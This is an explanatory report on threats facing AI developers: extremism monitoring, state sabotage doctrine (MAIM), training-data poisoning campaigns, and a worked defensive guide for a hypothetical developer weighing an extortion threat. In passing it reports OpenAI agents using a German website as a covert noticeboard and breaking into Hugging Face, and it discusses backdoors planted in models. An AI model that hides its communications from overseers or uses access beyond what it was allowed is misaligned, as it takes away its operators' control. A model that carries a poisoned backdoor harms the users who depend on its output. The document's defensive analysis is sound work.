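American police and intelligence agencies have started to look for "anti-tech extremism". Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* described leaked bulletins that Wired obtained. In one, a New York counterterrorism bureau warned that large protests over AI could turn into civil unrest and violent extremism within five years. The bulletins appear to group several ideologies, ordinary concerns and even online trolling together.

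Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, objected that agencies have long treated protest, or just strong opinions, as a sign of coming violence. He considers suspicious activity reports very unreliable because they often describe vague or innocent behaviour and leave room for an officer's biases. Many people could come under suspicion. Tom's Hardware reported that seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre nearby, and their complaints are mostly about electricity prices, water and noise.

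A search for threatening words will also pick up arguments about policy. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes a 2023 TIME article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that countries should agree on a moratorium and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was proposing that governments enforce an international agreement, which is very different from encouraging a private person to start a fire, but software that looks for talk of destroying data centres might flag both.

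The security case for monitoring is that some attackers show warning signs before they act. Anthropic told the Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" and that its staff were already following several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police. That suggests the tracking identifies some real threats, but the company didn't say how many other people it follows, so outsiders can't tell how often it tracks people who pose no threat.

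Even a good system will mostly flag harmless people, because so few critics are violent. Suppose 10,000 people write angrily about Larkfield in a year and five of them would attempt violence. A system that flags four of those five and 2% of everyone else would flag about 204 people, about 200 of them harmless. If the only consequence is that a receptionist recognizes a face, Larkfield might reasonably accept those errors in return for four warnings. If the names go to the police as suspected extremists, the harm is much greater, and other critics may stop speaking up.

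Treating critics as suspects can also weaken deterrence, as false accusations generally do, and may lose a developer useful allies. The suspect in the Altman case had been active two years earlier on a forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, another critic of the industry. Members of such groups may be the first to notice when someone starts talking about violence, but they are less likely to report it to a company that spies on them.

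Larkfield should therefore base its monitoring on conduct, such as direct threats, attempts to enter the building or efforts to find an employee's home. It shouldn't add people to its watch list for attending a protest or calling for a ban on AI. Someone outside the security team should review the list regularly and remove names, because otherwise it will eventually contain mostly people who did nothing threatening.

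### When states threaten sabotage

Governments may also want a rival's AI development stopped. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no major power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage such a project, and the threat could make all of them hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

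*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and poisoned models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It cites as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's.

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI development is easier to believe than an ordinary extortionist. It gains from delaying a rival it fears, so it has a reason to carry out the threat, and it has much less reason to attack if the rival really stops. The dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mostly about whether a state would know when to act and what would happen afterwards.

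Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, pointed out that a country under nuclear attack knows who launched the missiles, whereas an AI-assisted attack could imitate another nation's coding style. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. A state disrupts a project because it looks dangerous, and the prospect of disruption can discourage the project no matter who would carry it out. This answers the objection about deterring the project, but a victim that can't identify the saboteur may still retaliate against the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early acts of sabotage to serve as warnings, which are hard to interpret without knowing who sent them.

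Setting a threshold is another problem, because AI improves gradually and a rival can keep taking small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and Khoja proposed drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation without human involvement. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that such a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections say months to years, and that the line needn't be exact. They noted that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the limit lies. This example gives their argument some support, though rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the American power grid.

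A threshold is also useless if rivals can't see when someone crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney thought that American security probably wouldn't keep China from following technical developments. He added that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might see the progress and not feel threatened by it.

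The most serious objection concerns escalation. Wildeford and Delaney noted that China might decide against sabotage because a serious cyberattack on an American project could provoke a nuclear response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argued that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, attackers could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the race towards superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that mutual inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. Their reply is persuasive if states would resort to sabotage anyway, but less so if an open policy of sabotage makes governments more willing to use it.

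Two Rand Corporation proposals do not rely on such threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) adds mutual restraint and assurances between rivals.

For an AI company, MAIM conflicts with resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. But every developer needs protection from thieves, and a spy can use a stolen password as easily as a criminal can. The conflict should be small for a company like Larkfield, because cancelling old credentials and keeping records of training data wouldn't stop a determined state. Moving a huge data centre underground might, but that decision is up to governments as much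 as the company.

### What a developer can still do

Denial is the most dependable tool because it works whatever the attacker wants. Against Poison Fountain, a developer can run collected code before training on it, and record which website each document came from so that it can remove a bad source later. Running the code won't catch every problem, since code can run without errors and still give wrong answers. Developers also need to secure their buildings. The man with the envelope got into Anthropic's lobby by walking in behind someone with a badge, which a turnstile makes much harder. Many companies had already increased personal security before this year's threats. Hindustan Times reported that 38.1% of technology companies in the S&P 500 disclosed spending on executive protection in 2025, up from 26.8% in 2021.

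Prosecution does more to stop a particular attacker than to discourage the next committed one. A suspect in jail can't attack again. A visit from the police may be enough to stop less determined people, such as someone who posts threats over a refund. Prosecution has little bearing on Poison Fountain, because its organizers are anonymous and no account mentions charges against a website owner for taking part.

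Insiders need separate attention, partly because Poison Fountain's organizers claim to be insiders. An employee who wanted to help the campaign could tell it what the company's filters miss, or change the filters. Larkfield should limit who knows how its filters work and require a second person to approve any change to them. It should apply the same rules to everyone, so that employees who raise safety concerns don't come under suspicion for it. Physical access matters too. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room is due to stand trial on 20 January 2027.

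Lawful channels for dissent might keep some opponents from turning to sabotage. An employee who can take a safety concern to the board, and get an answer, has less reason to leak files or tamper with data. Developers could also give outside critics a named contact and publish replies to serious complaints. These measures cost little, but there is no good evidence of how much sabotage they prevent. They would probably not stop someone who believes that AI is about to cause human extinction and that only violence can prevent it; the suspect in the Altman case had already found a lawful campaign to join.

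A developer also has to keep its answers to critics separate from its answers to threats. Suppose a group of researchers has been asking Larkfield to delay its next model for an extra safety test, and the objector then demands the same delay in an anonymous message. If Larkfield agrees the following week, the objector may conclude that threats work, but refusing for that reason alone would mean giving up a sensible precaution because of a threat. Larkfield can reduce this problem by deciding such requests on a fixed schedule and publishing its reasons, so that anyone can see whether it was considering the test before the threat arrived.

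## Handling a threat when it arrives

The sender demanding $2 million gave Larkfield a week to answer. Larkfield already decided most of its answer when it adopted its refusal policy, so it can spend the week finding out what happened and limiting the harm. It has to take these steps in the right order, because logs disappear, intruders notice when somebody cancels a password, and some legal deadlines are shorter than a week.

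### Keeping the evidence and protecting people

Whoever opens the message should save the original, including the technical headers that record its route, any attachments and the payment address. Larkfield should also switch off the automatic deletion of its logs and copy suspect machines before anyone cleans them. Copying the machines delays repairs by a few hours. Many companies instead pass around a screenshot and wipe the infected laptop, then find that they have lost login records an investigator needs.

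The exact wording of a threat can reveal a bluff. In 2016, more than 100 businesses received emails from a group calling itself the Armada Collective, which threatened to knock them offline with a flood of traffic (a denial-of-service attack). *Empty DDoS Threats* (Prince, 2016), an article by the chief executive of the security company Cloudflare, reported that the group had told several victims to send the same amount to the same Bitcoin address. The group therefore couldn't tell who had paid, a flaw nobody could have noticed without the original emails.

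If a message names an employee, gives a home address or hints at violence, the company should call the police and warn the person at risk immediately, before checking whether the threat is real. A needless warning does little harm. Companies usually go wrong by treating the message as a computer problem and leaving it in the IT department's queue. The mistake becomes obvious when the employee first hears of the threat from a reporter. Larkfield's message doesn't mention anyone, but the stolen files might include staff addresses.

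### Cutting off access

Larkfield can lock the intruder out immediately, or watch for a few hours to learn which accounts they use. Watching may reveal a second way in, but it also gives the intruder time to do more damage. Since this sender claims to have altered training data, Larkfield should lock them out immediately. It should cancel every exposed credential at the same time, because an intruder who sees one password fail has good reason to use the others quickly.

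Mistral AI told users in its advisory on the May attack to replace every secret that an affected machine could reach, and to check private caches and stored software images for the compromised versions. The same worm reached OpenAI, where the attackers obtained login details for some other code repositories, though CNews reported that nobody had used them in new attacks. Companies often cancel only the credential that the sender of a threat mentions. They find out that this wasn't enough when, after the clean-up, an account logs in from an unfamiliar place or the sender quotes a new email.

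### Old files or a new theft

Testing a claim means looking for evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were false. The second offer of Mistral's code shows why a genuine file may not be enough. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that an advertisement titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum on 17 September, and that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. Amir found repository names that had also appeared in the May offer, and suggested checking the files' dates and whether any credentials in them still worked.

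The shared names are weak evidence of a resale, because a new thief would have found many of the same repositories. Dates are better evidence. A file that Mistral created after the May clean-up would point to a new intrusion, while a collection with no files later than May would suggest that somebody was reselling the old ones. But anyone can change a file's date, so Mistral should compare the file's contents with its own version history. If the text matches a version that programmers wrote in July, the thief can't have taken it in May.

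A working credential is harder to interpret. If Mistral issued it after the clean-up, somebody has probably broken in again. If it is older, Mistral missed it during the clean-up, and the May thieves or anyone who bought their files could have used it without a new theft. Either way, Mistral would have to cancel it and check where it had been used.

Old files alone wouldn't rule out a new theft, since a seller can hold back the recent ones. Outsiders can't run most of these tests because only Mistral has the full version history. The company has an interest in its denial being believed, but it is also best placed to know whether the denial is true.

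### Testing a claim of contamination

A developer's records may show within minutes whether a software package was released without authorization. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) noted that Mistral's repository contained no tag, code change or release run for version 2.4.6. The last legitimate version was 2.4.5, so somebody had uploaded 2.4.6 outside the company's normal release process.

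Checking training data takes longer. Larkfield can start by comparing the documents with its signed records and setting aside any that don't match. It can then train small models with and without the suspect documents and compare how they behave. It needs several of each because training runs differ by chance. A clear difference would support the sender's claim. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against it, because a small model might barely show the fault. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted were much weaker in their smaller models.

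Larkfield should also search for the behaviour the sender describes. If the sender claims the model will insert a security flaw into banking software, staff can ask the model for thousands of pieces of banking software and inspect them. If the flaw appeared in 2% of the answers, about 150 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But this works only if the requests happen to include the trigger, which the sender hasn't revealed.

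The most common mistake in testing a threat is to treat proof of one claim as proof of all of them. A genuine piece of code shows that the sender may have Larkfield's code, but it is almost no evidence about poisoned documents. Larkfield has made this mistake if its notes record a single probability for the whole message.

### How often such threats are empty

Larkfield needs to estimate what share of such messages are genuine before it looks at any sample. No public figures exist for AI developers, and the closest comparisons are threats to poison food or to flood websites with traffic.

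In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol painkillers that somebody had laced with cyanide. Time reported that the authorities counted 270 product-tampering incidents over the following month. The Los Angeles Times' *Pepsi Case Was Quick to Tamper With Public Mind* (1993) gave later figures from the Food and Drug Administration, which verified 137 of 874 complaints (16%) in 1983, 166 of 1,714 (10%) in 1986 and 48 of 230 (21%) in 1992. These were complaints rather than extortion threats, and many came from customers who thought something was wrong with a product.

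Lance (1988) says in *Product Tampering*, an FBI magazine article, that people rarely carry out threats to tamper with products, though the article's published summary gives no percentage. In *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies*, Brainard and Hunter (2016) collected 224 actual or threatened attacks on food between 1946 and 2015. Sixty were threats that nobody carried out, mostly attempts at extortion. In 140 cases somebody swallowed the poison, and about eight of those followed a warning. These figures suggest that attackers carried out roughly eight of 68 threats, or 12%.

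The true share is probably lower, because Brainard and Hunter left out rumours and vague threats, and newspapers are more likely to report a poisoning than a threat that nobody carried out. A company that has received no threats can still be at risk, since in their data 94% of actual poisonings came without one.

Denial-of-service threats can be even emptier. Prince couldn't find any attacks by the 2016 Armada Collective, although nearly all the victims he knew of had refused to pay. The group still collected more than $100,000. In 2020 the FBI warned that thousands of organisations had received similar demands, according to Akamai, another company that sells protection from such attacks. Akamai (2020) knew of no case in which the extortionists carried out the threatened follow-up attack after the deadline. Both companies had a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, which makes these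 reports more believable.

But a company that assumed every such email was a bluff would have been wrong about the original Armada Collective, whose name the 2016 group had borrowed. The original group usually began with a small attack to prove its ability, as SecurityWeek reported, and followed the methods of a gang called DD4BC, which launched 141 attacks in a year. Cloudflare suspected that the two were the same gang. Even these attackers exaggerated, claiming to send 500 gigabits of traffic per second when Cloudflare never saw more than 60.

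These rates apply only loosely to Larkfield. The Armada emails were nearly identical and cost almost nothing to send, whereas the message Larkfield received describes Larkfield's own systems and includes a sample. A claim to have poisoned training data is more like a claim to have poisoned food, because the victim can't easily check either one. Food is easier to reach, though, since anyone can walk into a shop.

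Publicity also changes the share of reports that are genuine. Encyclopedia.com's *Product Tampering* says that reports rose from 20 to 200 in the month after somebody found pins and needles in Girl Scout cookies in 1984. If one of the first 20 reports was genuine and the extra 180 were all false, the genuine share fell from 5% to 0.5%. Larkfield should likewise lower its starting estimate of the chance that a threat is genuine if the message arrives just after a famous attack on another developer.

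### What the sample adds

Larkfield's 50% chance that the sender has what the message claims came from a calculation like this one. Its staff started with a 5% chance that an anonymous message of this kind is genuine. The message included a list of file names and a few lines of code, both of which matched Larkfield's own. The staff thought that 80% of genuine senders would include such a sample, and that 4% of false ones could produce it, perhaps because they once worked for a contractor or found code that an engineer had posted by accident. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

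Out of 1,000 such messages, 50 would be genuine, and 40 of those would include the sample. Of the 950 false ones, 38 would include it. So 40 of the 78 messages with the sample, or about 51%, would be genuine. If we assume, as before, a 60% chance that a genuine sender acts after a refusal, p is about 0.3.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate and on how easily an impostor could get the sample. After a leak like Mistral's, real files may circulate among criminals, so suppose 40% of impostors could produce one.

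| Starting chance that the message is genuine | After a sample that 4% of false senders could produce | After a sample that 40% could produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 5% | 51% | 10% |
| 20% | 83% | 33% |

Larkfield can get better evidence by choosing the sample itself, such as the first ten lines of a file that has never left the company. Suppose that 70% of genuine senders would answer correctly and only 1% of impostors could. A correct answer would raise the probability that the sender is genuine from 51% to about 99%. Without one, that probability would fall to about 24%, and p to about 0.15. However, asking shows the sender that somebody at Larkfield is reading, which may bring more messages.

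The sample came from the code, so Larkfield should estimate the chance of poisoning separately. Suppose it thinks only half of the senders who really took its code also altered its data. Of the $20 million loss, $14 million comes from retraining and delay, and $6 million from the leak. The expected cost of refusing is then 0.3 × $6 million + 0.15 × $14 million, or $3.9 million instead of $6 million.

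### Police and regulators

In the United States the threat is itself a crime, even if the sender is bluffing. Section 875 of the federal criminal code covers threats to property or reputation sent across state lines to extort money. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers demands backed by a threat to damage a computer or reveal data stolen from one. The law Congress passed after the Tylenol murders carries penalties of up to life in prison, but it concerns goods such as food and medicine and is unlikely to apply to an AI model.

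Larkfield can therefore go to the police before it has finished testing the claim, and it should, because they may recognise the wording or be able to trace the payment address. Companies often wait until they are certain, and by then other firms may have deleted records the police need.

American law has no general requirement that victims report crimes, so what a developer must report to regulators depends on what it lost and what kind of company it is. These are the main rules in force in late 2026.

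| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Companies listed on US stock markets | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Four business days after deciding that it does |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the largest models | Certain safety incidents, such as tampering with a model's weights that injures somebody | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
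| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Anyone responsible for personal data that the law covers | A breach likely to put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay |

American states also have laws on notifying people whose personal data has been stolen. A 2022 federal law requires companies in critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but these deadlines don't apply until the government's final rules take effect.

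The EU has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reported in September that the European Commission had received an incident report about OpenAI agents that used a German website as a noticeboard for weeks. The Commission's spokesman said such reports had to be accurate about the measures the company proposed. A standard form has existed since November 2025, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*.

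That report concerned a company's own systems misbehaving, so it is a poor guide to extortion. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a poisoned model that hurt customers might qualify, but stolen training code normally wouldn't. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argued that the Act covered the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but may not cover future incidents. A voluntary code of practice goes further than the Act and gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights.

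If the files stolen from Larkfield include personal data about customers in Europe, the company may have only 72 hours to report the breach, less than half the time the sender has allowed for the ransom. If it plans around the sender's deadline, it could miss the reporting deadline.

### Deciding whether to pay

Larkfield decides after the tests whether to pay, but the results hardly affect its decision. Even if it were certain that the sender had everything, Larkfield's revised estimates would put p at 0.6 and q at 0.56. The payment rule would then allow at most 0.04 × $20 million, or $800,000, far below the $2 million demanded. The tests matter more for the clean-up, since Larkfield doesn't want to repeat part of its training based only on the sender's claim.

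Paying also won't protect Larkfield if the sender has given other victims the same payment address and the same price, as the Armada Collective did in 2016, because the sender can't tell from the payment who paid.

Paying an unknown person may also be illegal. American sanctions forbid payments to certain people, groups and countries, and the Treasury can fine a company even if it didn't know who it was paying. In a 2021 advisory on ransomware, the Treasury said it would treat a prompt, complete report to the police as a significant reason for leniency. For a payment of this size, the maximum civil fine is at least twice the amount paid. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Larkfield's sender is under sanctions, in which case the fine would be exactly twice the payment. Each dollar of ransom then costs $1.20 on average, so the most worth paying falls from $400,000 to about $333,000. Other payments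 may also be banned, depending on the country and the kind of organisation.

Managers rarely abandon a refusal policy openly. They are more likely to call a particular demand an exception, or to hire a negotiator who starts discussing prices before the board has met. Larkfield can spot this by checking whether anyone has bought cryptocurrency or named a sum.

### The Uber case

Companies that pay an extortionist may also call the payment something else. In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had taken data from its systems, including records of 57 million users and drivers, and demanded a six-figure sum. Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 in bitcoin through the company's bug bounty programme, which rewarded researchers for reporting security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely said they had taken no data.

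The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to it about the company's security ten days before he learned of the new theft. He didn't tell the agency about the theft, which Uber's new management disclosed a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of actively concealing a serious crime. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Prosecutors pointed out that the same hackers had gone on to steal data from Lynda.com and tried to extort that company too.

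Sullivan was convicted because he concealed the breach while a regulator was asking questions. The conviction doesn't mean that paying a ransom is a crime, or that staying silent always is. A genuine bounty goes to somebody who followed published rules and reported a flaw without threatening anyone. If the person has already copied customers' records and named a price, the payment is a ransom, even if it is invoiced as a bounty. Other signs of a ransom are a sum far above the programme's usual limit and a contract that contradicts the company's own logs.

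### Telling those affected

Customers need to know what to do before Larkfield knows everything that happened. Mistral published its advisory on 12 May, the day it removed the contaminated packages. The advisory listed the affected versions, gave commands for finding them and explained who was not at risk. Mistral revised it over the next two days and changed the severity rating for the npm packages when its investigation produced new findings. Customers whose passwords a worm may have stolen needed the advice before the investigation was finished.

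A company under pressure tends to make a statement that is accurate but too narrow. If Larkfield announced that its hosted service was unaffected but didn't mention the stolen code, customers might learn of the theft from the seller. Larkfield should say what it has checked, what it hasn't, and when it will report again.

The developer should also withhold one detail of the message from the public, such as the payment address or an odd phrase. Publicity attracts copycats, and the police can use that detail to tell them from the original sender.

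Publishing the rest can help other companies. Within days of Prince's article, victims who searched for the Armada Collective found a page explaining that its threats were empty. The group stopped using the name but didn't give up. Paine reported in *Lizard Squad Ransom Threats* that the same kind of email was soon arriving under another hacking group's name.

### Reviewing the case

Suppose the week ends and nobody has published Larkfield's code. Since 40% of genuine senders would also have done nothing, the chance that the message was genuine falls only from 51% to about 30%. Larkfield should therefore keep watching criminal forums and searching its training data. Many companies close the case when the deadline passes, then later find their files for sale. Mistral's code was on a forum again four months after the May theft.

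The review should also compare the staff's estimates with what happened. If they wrote down a 51% chance on the third day, they can later see whether such estimates tend to be too high, and adjust the 5% they start from next time. Without written figures, people tend to remember their estimates as more accurate than they were. Someone should also be assigned to check that each repair was made. When no one is named as responsible for the recommendations, the same weakness, such as a compromised password, often reappears in the next incident.
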